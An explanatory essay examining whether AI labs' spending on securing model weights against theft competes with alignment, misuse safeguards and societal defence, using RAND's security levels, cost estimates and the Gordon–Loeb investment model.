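# Whether AI weight security and other safety spending compete for the same budget

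## What would it mean for weight security and other safety spending to compete?

AI companies spend money to protect their models from theft, to make them behave well, and to stop customers from misusing them. Governments and charitable funders pay for some of this work too, and for protection outside the companies, such as disease surveillance. Some people who worry about AI risk think too much goes to security, because a determined state will steal the models anyway and the money would do more good elsewhere. Cutting security spending only helps in this way if the money saved would go to those other uses, and it might go into a larger training run instead.

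### What a thief gets

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model for very little compared with the cost of making it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND compares reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with an estimated cost of half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would still need chips and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together), though RAND thought the weights themselves might reveal the architecture.

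Weights are also an unusually well-defined thing to guard. They form a single digital object, which runs to terabytes for the largest models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of which can leak in one short conversation.

A company whose weights are stolen loses an expensive asset, and the theft can also harm others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the thief would also lack a legitimate developer's reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is limited reassurance,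 because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

### RAND's five security levels

Weight security means the measures, from passwords to armed guards, that stop outsiders or insiders from stealing a model's weights. RAND sorted these measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each level should defeat. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

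| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | Multifactor login, a log of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Access only through a restricted software interface; two independent layers of security |
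| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Cost and effort rise steeply from one level to the next. RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system can. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable and suggested that developing and installing the missing tools might take about five years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt at a standard for data centres that would meet SL5.

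The leading companies are around the middle of the scale. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 (according to Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Yet in its own risk report that August, Anthropic had said its current safeguards did not cover state attackers who chain together unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could defend against them. Much of the disputed spending is therefore the future cost of moving from SL3 to SL4 and SL5.

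### What the other safety money buys

Alignment is work to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. AI companies pay for much of it, and charities and governments give grants to outside researchers. The essay *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that the major labs already spend enormous sums on safety work, counting both testing and monitoring of how their models behave and research to make them work better with people.

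Misuse safeguards stop customers from getting dangerous help. A company can train its model to refuse certain requests. It can also filter questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who keep asking for such help. It usually pays for these safeguards as part of running the product.

Societal defence is protection outside the AI company. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner suggests it could include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, and teaching the operators of power grids and water systems about the attacks they are likely to face. Governments usually pay for the large items, and companies and charities also contribute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the work as a job for companies, governments and others.

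Theft affects these protections differently. A filter on the developer's servers has no effect on a stolen copy running elsewhere, and a thief with some skill can train refusals out of the model. A stockpile of masks remains just as useful after a theft. Alignment is harder to classify, because a stolen model keeps its training until the thief changes it, and whatever the developer learned about alignment remains useful for the next model. A protection that still reduces harm after the weights are stolen is called a theft-robust safeguard, and most of today's examples belong to societal defence.

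### The argument for moving the money

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage half-jokingly uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that nobody can protect AI systems from theft by a sophisticated state, or at least that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. Someone with this view could easily argue that if a capable state will steal the weights anyway, money for preventing the theft should go instead to defences that would still work afterwards.

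Toner reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Once somebody has built a model with a given ability, the cost of reproducing that ability falls fast, so dangerous abilities will spread within a few years even if nobody steals anything. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer and wants society to use it to prepare. Toner also wants the buffer to be longer, and values the current practice of keeping the newest models private because it gives society more time, so the argument does not support gutting security budgets. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to controls on how AI develops and spreads. *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, an essay series on the race to build advanced AI, is at the opposite end from the doomers and holds that no other investment matters if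 China can steal the weights.

The argument for moving money needs two premises. One is that the security spending achieves little. The other is that the money can move.

Evidence on whether spending on weight security achieves little is mixed. RAND's doubts about SL5 support the pessimists, as does distillation, which copies a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies said six Chinese firms had extracted abilities from leading American models this way. But Brundage argues that weights are promising to defend because they are huge, almost nobody needs to handle them directly, and engineers can limit how fast data leaves a data centre. Brundage also doubts that distillation will always give an attacker everything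 the weights would. Among the experts RAND consulted, some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Even the full pessimistic case applies only to spending on the highest security levels, which are meant to stop states. SL3 is meant to keep out criminals and disloyal employees, and it can do that even if a state could still get in. A criminal gang with a stolen model also poses a different problem from a government with the same model.

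Even if the pessimists are right about that part, cutting security spending would not necessarily help. If a lab saves $100 million on security and spends it on more computing power, the weights become somewhat easier to steal and nobody gains a vaccine or an alignment result. Whether the savings would go to other safety work is a question about budgets, which experts on hacking have no special ability to answer.

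### The displacement rate

One number captures most of what is at issue. The displacement rate is the fall in other safety spending caused by each extra dollar of weight security:

displacement rate = fall in other safety spending ÷ increase in weight security spending

A hypothetical lab spends $300 million a year on weight security and $200 million on other safety work, then raises its security spending to $400 million.

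| Other safety spending afterwards | Displacement rate | Source of the extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0 | All from outside safety: investors, profits, other departments |
| $170 million | 0.3 | $30 million from other safety, $70 million from outside |
| $100 million | 1 | All from other safety |

At a rate of 1, the lab behaves as if it had a fixed $500 million for security and safety together. At a rate of 0, spending on one does not affect spending on the other.

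The rate can also be negative. If other safety spending rose to $220 million because of the extra security spending, the rate would be −0.2. This could happen if one kind of spending supports the other. The forum post *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights* says that theft could damage alignment efforts. If that is right, alignment work is worth more to a lab whose weights are safe, so the lab has a reason to fund more of it.

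Published budgets, where they exist, don't show the displacement rate directly, because the rate compares actual spending with what a lab would have spent without the security increase. AI companies have been growing fast, so all their budget lines can rise at once. Suppose a lab raises security spending by $100 million, and its other safety spending rises from $200 million to $260 million that year but would otherwise have reached $290 million. Both budgets grew, but the displacement rate is 0.3 because other safety spending is $30 million lower than it would have been.

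The rate can also differ between increases and cuts. Suppose the lab raises security spending after a break-in and takes $30 million of the $100 million from its alignment team. Two years later it reverses the increase. Its managers don't have to give the $30 million back, and if all the savings go to computing power, the rate for the cut is 0, although the rate for the increase was 0.3. The rate for increases shows how much new security spending would take from alignment, but a plan to fund other defences by cutting security depends on a high rate for cuts.

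Three terms from economics help explain why the rate might be high or low. Money is fungible when its owner can move it freely from one use to another. Cash in a company's general account is fungible, unlike a government grant that the law reserves for vaccines. People are less fungible than cash, since a specialist in data-centre hardware cannot retrain as an alignment researcher in a month.

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Brundage describes one in a hypothetical case where a company suffers a break-in that the public never hears about. The break-in harms users and national security, but the company loses neither money nor reputation. A company that counts only its own losses will tend to spend too little on preventing such harm.

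A public good protects everyone once it exists, whether or not they paid for it. Disease surveillance, for example, provides early warnings that help a whole city, not only the taxpayers who funded it. Because each potential funder can hope that someone else will pay, money that an AI lab saves on weight security would not naturally go to a public good, however useful.

### Three possible answers

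Weight security and other kinds of safety spending, such as alignment and vaccines, might each have their own budget. Changing one budget would then not affect the others, so the displacement rate would be close to 0.

Weight security and other safety work might instead share one budget. A chief executive, a finance ministry or a foundation's board, for example, would set a total for safety and divide it up, so each extra dollar for security would leave about a dollar less for the other uses.

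Weight security and other safety work could also compete for staff and time, even if their budgets are separate. Brundage thinks security burdens an AI company mainly by slowing it down, and that the direct costs matter less. Restricting access to the weights limits what some employees can contribute, and dividing up a company's secrets means fewer people look at each research problem. An alignment researcher who waits a week for permission to run an experiment loses a week of alignment work, even though the alignment budget hasn't changed.

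## What does weight security cost?

Besides slowing research, protecting weights costs an AI company money, ties up scarce specialists and may delay the opening of a new data centre.

| Cost | Measures that cause most of it |
|---|---|
| Money | Guards, secure buildings, shielded equipment, outside experts who attempt break-ins |
| Specialist staff | Searching for unknown software flaws, watching for disloyal insiders, staffing rooms where nobody may be alone |
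| Slower research | Fewer people with access to the weights, reviews of code, limits on data leaving the secure area |
| Late openings | Special construction, chips with new security features, vetting of staff |

### What each level adds

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of things that any careful large company already does. RAND advises a company at SL1 to buy existing security products, because home-made ones are likely to introduce new flaws. SL2 means doing the basics without gaps: physical security keys for logging in, guards at the data centre, outside reviews, rewards for people who report flaws, and qualified staff available at all hours. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about these two levels. The cost is mainly financial and probably small by a leading lab's standards.

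Research starts to suffer at SL3, because guarding against insiders means far fewer people may have access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary or impossible. RAND thought the restricted interface, if well designed, could reduce the conflict between security and research by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it. The rest of SL3's cost is largely salaries and contracts. The lab hires people who have dealt with advanced hacking groups, pays an elite outside team to attack its systems, and checks its suppliers, including those that provide air conditioners.

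At SL4, RAND wants hardware, not just software, to protect the most critical points, which may change how a lab sets up its data centres. With confidential computing, for example, the hardware shields the weights even while a program is using them. The security team must be able to discover unknown software flaws itself and needs experience with intelligence agencies, so the lab has few people to recruit from. RAND expected significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than at the lower levels, but experts disagreed heatedly about how much greater. Some thought a lab could limit the rate at which data leaves its systems with little harm to legitimate work, while others expected severe harm.

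Besides the isolated network, SL5 calls for suppliers that are either in-house or extremely reliable, and for mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed. Some of its measures use up computing time, such as constant inference time, which means holding back quick answers so that their timing reveals nothing. Others make breakdowns last longer, since engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. RAND thought labs would probably need help from the national security community to implement all the measures, and that some of the work, such as rethinking how to build data centres, might take years.

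RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that a builder could start on today with proven technology, which qualifies RAND's 2024 conclusion that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The facility would only run already-trained models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training a new model at SL5, or serving millions of customers from an SL5 site, still involves unsolved problems.

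RAND generally advised labs to finish one security level before paying for the next. But it advised a lab that must move up several levels within a few years to start early on whatever takes longest.

### Why the SL5 standard starts with buildings, chips and people

The draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues dated March 2026, follows the logic of that exception. It is meant to let labs reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it. The draft therefore covers only the measures with long lead times and leaves many others for later versions. It adds requirements to ten families of controls from the US government's standard catalogue, including access rules, staff screening and supply chains. It is designed to defend against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

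The design puts the lab's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network are "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave sits in a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Transfers too large for that limit have to go on encrypted disks that someone carries. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which the draft treats as an open question.

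Much of this is hard to add to a finished building. The walls, floor and ceiling of a secure area must form a continuous shell, with shielding to keep radio signals from escaping and no windows unless a safety code requires them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a typical American data centre takes 24 months from project approval to running chips. At that pace, a hardened site opening at the end of 2028 needs approval by about the end of 2026, and its designers must know about the shielding by then.

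Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the surrounding computer or tampers with the chip itself. These features take years to develop, and manufacturers have to include them before they finalise a chip's design for production. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short, for instance, because some of their protections depend on a separate processor. A lab that has already bought a hundred thousand chips cannot pay to have the missing circuits added. It might get round some of the gaps by running only programs it has checked in advance, but that would complicate its own engineering.

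The workforce also takes time to assemble. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the top level may enter the secure area without an escort. They fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, sit for interviews, and repeat the screening every 13 months. Two of them must be present at all times, which takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. Even at an assumed $500,000 each, eight people cost only about $4 million a year, so the difficulty is finding and vetting them.

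Government vetting would be more thorough than anything a company can do alone, and Thiergart and colleagues think labs may need it. But in the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, co-lead of the task force behind the standard, argued that American clearance procedures are too slow for AI companies, which employ many technical staff who are not citizens. Thiergart also doubted that frontier engineers would move to the desert to work beside a remote data centre.

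According to the same talk, splitting up information as strictly as government secrecy programmes do would reduce productivity too much. The standard limits this loss by concentrating its strictest rules in the enclaves, where nobody may write and run code interactively and every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers can quickly try out new code in confined environments. The restrictions most affect people who need the weights themselves, including alignment researchers who study a model's internal workings.

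### What the published dollar figures cover

There appears to be no published estimate of what it would cost a lab to reach SL3, SL4 or SL5. The nearest figure is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy proposal by Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report. It suggests that the American government build full-scale SL5 facilities with private partners, at a cost of "tens of billions". That figure covers whole data centres, though, and an ordinary large data centre also costs tens of billions, so the extra cost of security could be a small or large part of it.

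The cost of weight security can be compared with what labs spend on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended share prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. The first version, from a few weeks earlier, showed roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). One percent of the newer total is about $9 billion, spread over almost two decades. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and one percent of that is about $700 million. These one-percent figures are illustrations, not estimates of what security costs.

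Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with a gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion to build and equip. Servers and other IT hardware account for $30 billion, and everything else, including the building, accounts for $14 billion. Thick walls, shielding and secure entrances would add to the $14 billion, while chips with better security features and the shielded racks that hold them would add to the hardware cost.

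The following calculations use those figures, but the headcount, salary and percentages are assumptions chosen only to show orders of magnitude. Each level's cost is in addition to the cost of the levels below it.

| Level | Assumption | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 200 more specialists at $500,000 a year each | $100 million a year for the whole lab |
| SL4 | Secure hardware adds 1% to the IT equipment | $300 million per gigawatt |
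| SL5 | Hardened construction adds 10% to everything else | $1.4 billion per gigawatt |

Hardening the site to SL5 would add about 3 percent to its price but only about 2 percent to its yearly cost, because buildings last longer than servers. Epoch AI's model of a typical one-gigawatt site spreads each purchase over its useful life and includes the cost of capital, so a dollar of construction costs 13 cents a year and a dollar of servers costs 24 cents. The extra $1.4 billion comes to about $180 million a year, against $8.5 billion a year for the whole site. If hardening raised construction costs by 50 percent instead of 10, it would add about $900 million a year, roughly a tenth of the site's yearly cost.

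Security measures that slow the chips down can cost as much as physical protection. If encryption and checks used up 2 percent of a site's computing capacity, the loss would be worth about $170 million a year, nearly as much as the hardened building costs.

The lab may not pay for any of this directly. Anthropic's spending commitments are largely to other companies, so a landlord or cloud provider would often do the construction and recover the cost through the price it charges. That may be changing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres, where it would decide what to build and pay for it directly.

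### What a three-month delay costs

Delays could easily cost more than materials. In the Carnegie study, a 100-megawatt American data centre that opens a year late loses over $500 million in lifetime value, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. At that rate, if building a secure shell and vetting the staff delayed the opening by three months, the loss would be about $125 million.

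That shortcut gives too low an answer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran their model for several lengths of delay, and the cost doesn't rise in a straight line:

| Delay | Loss in lifetime value | Average loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $59 million |
| 6 months | $353 million | $59 million |
| 12 months | $543 million | $45 million |
| 18 months | $877 million | $49 million |

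The better estimate for a three-month delay is therefore $178 million, though it is rough. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built the model mainly on public data and trust its trends more than any single number. The $178 million is also not a direct expense. A site of this size brings in nearly $200 million a month once fully running, so a three-month delay postpones almost $600 million of income, most of which still arrives later.

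Security delays may also differ from the delays in the model, which come mostly from waiting for permits and electricity. If builders install the shielding while the site is waiting for its grid connection, the security adds no delay. But if the chips have arrived and the site stands idle because the staff haven't passed their vetting, the loss could be larger than in the model, since chips are the most expensive part. Nobody knows which case is more typical. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, so there is no record of how long such a project takes.

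A 100-megawatt site is no longer big enough for training the most advanced models. Multiplying by ten gives a loss of about $1.8 billion for a gigawatt site that opens three months late, which is more than the $1.4 billion assumed above for hardening it. The comparison is crude, but a lab that cares about cost should probably worry more about delays than about the price of hardening. For a lab that trains its own models, a late site also delays the next model, and a competitor may use those months to get ahead.

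### What money can and cannot buy quickly

Most direct security costs are small compared with a leading lab's capital spending. These include nearly everything up to SL3, and the guards, walls and shielded racks of the higher levels, provided the surcharges are anywhere near the ones assumed here. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. But security can still be expensive compared with other safety work. One percent of Anthropic's computing bill for the coming year would exceed the $500 million that the hypothetical lab in the displacement example spent on security and safety together.

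A larger budget helps much less with the remaining requirements, at least within a year or two. Chip designs change on the manufacturers' schedule. There are few experienced specialists, and a lab that outbids its rivals for them leaves those rivals less secure. Better vetting may require new legal powers that only a government can grant. The standard also requires labs to screen incoming data for hidden attacks, but no one has yet found a way to do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

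Most of the slowdown in research starts only when the lab switches the strict rules on. Nevo and Thiergart and colleagues both recommend preparing for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use it. Preparation takes money and some specialists' time, but researchers can carry on much as before. A lab that skips the preparation saves that money, but if it decides in 2028 that it needs SL5 and its chips lack the right features, it will have to wait for another generation of chips, however much it is willing to pay.

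## How much security would a lab buy to protect its own property?

A lab that didn't care about safety would still want to keep its weights secret, because a competitor with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the training. If this motive is strong enough, weight security is an ordinary business expense, like insurance, and the lab will pay for it no matter how much it spends on alignment. The displacement rate would then be close to 0, at least for the security the lab buys for this reason.

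### The property argument

Besides its weights, a lab has valuable research know-how. RAND warned in a 2026 report that a leak of this know-how could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. A lab cannot protect it without also securing the weights, because a thief can work out some of the lab's methods from them. RAND therefore treats suitable weight security as the foundation for protecting know-how and adds further measures.

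RAND noted in 2024 that labs have always had a commercial motive to secure their models. In a talk that year, *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, called the weights extremely valuable intellectual property. Ladish thought existing incentives might take companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but argued that this would not be enough and that no company was likely to reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. On this view, protecting property would justify a separate security budget only up to SL3 or SL4.

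Labs' security since then has roughly fit Ladish's expectation. In 2022 Anthropic's security team consisted of two part-time people, one of them Ladish. By early 2024 it had a few dozen members and was about to double. The Californian and European rules on weight security came later, so they can't explain that growth, although Anthropic's concern about safety may explain some of it. In the same talk, Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. The Financial Times report of December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The two judgements aren't strictly comparable, but the labs still seem to be no more secure than Ladish expected commercial motives to make them, even though their models became far more valuable in between.

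Companies with valuable property don't always protect it even to SL3. In 2022 a loosely organised hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and stole source code, information about its graphics cards, and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. The hackers got in by tricking people, without advanced tools. They also broke into Microsoft and Okta, which manages other companies' logins. Governments have similar trouble with better-equipped thieves. Chinese hackers stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost over $50 billion, partly by starting with less secure contractors.

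A theft doesn't prove that the owner spent too little on security. No company can afford perfect security, and a sensible one stops spending once removing the remaining risk would cost more than the losses it expects from that risk.

### What customers, investors and the law add

Business customers send AI companies confidential documents and code, so a lab that wants their business needs secure logins, good monitoring and fast patching of security flaws. Most of this also helps protect the weights. Customers have less reason to care about measures that protect only the weights, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the building, because they lose little if a foreign state copies the model but not their files.

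Jordan, in the short forum post *Hot Take*, is puzzled that investors don't seem to care more about security, even though the weights are a large part of what they are paying for. If several governments would immediately steal a highly capable model, the return on building it should look poor, yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round. Perhaps investors think theft is unlikely, or that it wouldn't reduce sales much, but they provided the money while the labs were far from SL5. *Situational Awareness* complained in 2024 that labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of important defence projects. If investors compare labs only with each other, they won't insist on SL5 when no lab offers it.

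Legal duties are a newer reason to spend on security, but so far they are mild. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenues above $500 million a year. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how it secures unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders. As enacted, the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could promise only SL2 and still comply. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

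The penalty for breaking the framework is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. A company must report a theft of weights to the state only once the theft has caused death or injury, and these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

The EU's requirements are more detailed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for the most advanced models, requires companies that sign it to keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, limit how many people have direct access, and run background checks on those who do. Each company must also set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outsiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. It must also cover any other attackers the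 company expects, which could include states, but each company decides for itself which attackers to expect.

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might also shape what people expect of labs elsewhere. The Californian law and the European code both cover security and the assessment of dangerous abilities, so a lab that neglected one to fund the other would risk breaking the same rules.

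### Putting a number on the commercial motive

Economists have a standard way of working out how much security a company should buy. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company that can spend money to make a break-in less likely. It chooses the amount z that minimises its total cost:

total cost = z + (probability of a breach after spending z) × (loss from a breach)

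Extra spending always reduces the risk, but each dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The company should therefore stop when another dollar of security would cut its expected loss by exactly one dollar. In one simple version, the probability of a breach is

v / (1 + az)

where v is the probability with no extra spending and a measures how effective the spending is. If L is the loss from a breach, the best amount to spend is

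z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

when avL is greater than 1, and nothing otherwise. When L counts only the company's own losses, the result is the private optimum, the amount of security that pays for itself.

Suppose a hypothetical lab has a 20 percent chance of losing the weights (v = 0.2), and a is 0.01 per $1 million. The first $100 million then halves the risk to 10 percent, and halving it again takes another $200 million. Suppose also that a theft would cost the lab $10 billion and everyone together, including the lab, $100 billion.

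| | Counting only the lab's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Best spending on security | $347 million | $1,314 million |
| Remaining chance of a theft | 4.5% | 1.4% |

A lab acting only on its commercial motive would leave about $970 million of security spending unfunded. If it paid that sum anyway, its own expected loss would fall by only about $306 million, leaving it about $660 million worse off. For everyone together, the same spending would be well worth its cost, because it would reduce the expected loss by about $3.1 billion.

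Gordon, Loeb and co-authors extended the model to externalities in 2015 by adding outsiders' losses. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise concluded that externalities can make it rational for companies to spend less on cybersecurity than is best for society.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate which part of the security budget could compete with alignment. The lab would spend the first $347 million for selfish reasons. Cutting $100 million from that would raise its expected loss by about $129 million, so a lab that understood its own interests would refuse. Self-interest gives the lab no reason to spend the other $970 million. If it spends any of that voluntarily, it does so out of concern for other people, which also motivates spending on alignment and misuse safeguards.

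This split assumes that the lab can raise money for anything that pays for itself. A lab short of cash might skip some profitable security, or pay for it out of the alignment budget even though the security has a commercial purpose.

### Where the formula fails

Gordon and Loeb are best known for the rule of thumb that a company should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on security. Expected loss here means the size of the loss multiplied by its probability before any extra spending. They proved the limit for two families of curves relating spending to risk. For the simple curve used above, the limit is only 25 percent. The hypothetical lab would serve its own interests best by spending 17 percent of its $2 billion expected loss.

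The 37 percent limit doesn't always hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs curves that satisfy all the original assumptions and justify spending up to 50 percent. Relaxing one technical condition brings the figure arbitrarily close to 100 percent. In that example, risk falls almost in a straight line as spending rises, and reaches zero at a definite price. The last dollar buys nearly as much protection as the first, so it can make sense to pay the full price. Nobody knows what the curve looks like for model weights, so a lab can't use the rule to determine whether it is overspending.

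A more serious problem is that Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They assumed a company that cares only about average results and would accept a small chance of disaster if the average were good enough. Most of us would pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster that kills many people, so $1,314 million is probably too low if the $100 billion represents something like a pandemic.

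The formula also treats the attacker as a fixed hazard, but more valuable property attracts more capable attackers. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* gives labs' valuable intellectual property as one reason states are likely to target them. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. For many systems, the defender should then spend more than Gordon and Loeb's formula recommends, sometimes as much as the entire potential loss. The best choice can also switch abruptly between spending everything and spending nothing as the system's initial vulnerability changes.

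Such jumps matter for the highest security levels, because a defence that falls just short of stopping a state may work no better against it than a much cheaper one. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, some experts think that today's commercial products and practices cannot protect any internet-connected system from a nation state. If they are right, a lab could double its spending on those products without making it appreciably harder for a state to break in.

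Suppose a state's chance of stealing the weights stays at 20 percent until the hypothetical lab spends $3 billion on security, and then drops to 2 percent. That spending would be worthwhile for society, because it would reduce everyone's combined expected loss by $18 billion. But the lab's own expected loss would fall by only $1.8 billion, so it wouldn't spend the $3 billion just to protect its property. If someone else contributed a little over $1.2 billion, the lab would find it worthwhile to pay the rest.

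A single threshold is too simple, because SL4 may stop a less capable state, or a capable one that has more important targets, even if it can't stop a determined effort by the most capable states. Spending between the thresholds isn't necessarily wasted if it pays for preparations the lab will need later.

Gordon and Loeb also found a case that resembles the pessimists' view of state theft. With their second family of curves, an extremely vulnerable secret is so expensive to protect that the company should spend nothing on protecting it. In their numerical example, spending is worthwhile only if an attack would have between about a 10 and 70 percent chance of succeeding without it. A lab that is almost certain a state will get in might therefore reasonably concentrate on defending against criminals and disloyal employees.

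Expecting better technology can also be a reason to spend less now. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and allows for sudden jumps in effectiveness. In some cases, a coming technological change lowers the best level of investment. This might apply to a lab waiting for more secure chips. Waiting can be sensible for products the lab can buy off the shelf, but it is a poor strategy for the parts of SL5 that take years to build.

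### Brundage's case that security has the weaker incentives

Brundage argues in *Why Security Comes First* that companies have weaker incentives to provide security, defined as protection against theft and tampering, than safety, defined as the absence of accidents. If this is right, labs' motive to protect their own property is weaker than it first appears, because a strong motive would mean they needed less encouragement to spend on security than on safety.

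One of Brundage's reasons is that a company with poor security may never discover that Russian or Chinese hackers have stolen from it, and may escape punishment if the theft stays secret. Another is that most of the loss falls on other people, as in the example above. Brundage also points out that a lab that gets far ahead on security may lose business to competitors who move faster.

Ladish makes a similar point about competition and calls it a tragedy of the commons, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Ladish guessed, without much confidence, that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but didn't break the figure down. That is far more than the few percent that hardened buildings would add to the cost of a data centre on the assumptions used earlier. Spending even a tenth of its budget on SL5 would seriously handicap a lab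 whose competitors didn't do the same.

How labs act when their own promises become hard to keep offers some support for Brundage. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reported that Anthropic added an exception for certain insiders to one of its security standards at the last minute. The blog presumed that Anthropic would soon have to meet the standard and couldn't meet the original version. That is a guess about motives, but the exception is the kind of change one would expect if stopping those insiders brought less commercial benefit than inconvenience.

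Whether companies have better incentives to invest in safety is less clear. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice or deletes a customer's files, the customer notices, so companies have a commercial reason to prevent visible failures. They have no such reason today to fix an alignment flaw that appears only in much more capable models. Brundage concedes that companies sometimes have incentives to cut corners on safety too, and doesn't attempt a full comparison. Brundage's conclusion is also about security "at least at the standard we should be aiming for", which for Brundage includes resisting well-resourced states.

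With that qualification, Brundage's view and the property argument are mostly compatible. A lab can have a good commercial reason to reach SL3 and a poor one to reach SL5. The two differ more on the level at which the commercial reason becomes too weak, which depends on how much a theft would cost the lab.

### When a theft costs the lab little

The hypothetical $10 billion loss may be too high, because models lose their value quickly. RAND reports that from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. At that rate, a competitor could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power. If the lab's loss from a theft fell in proportion, from $10 billion to $1.25 billion, the private optimum would drop from $347 million to about $58 million.

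But a lab always has a newest model, and most of its security, such as guards and a secure network, protects whichever model is on its servers. Fast ageing therefore weakens the case for protecting old weights much more than the case for a good security system. It also gives the lab a reason to concentrate its security efforts on the months before and just after a release.

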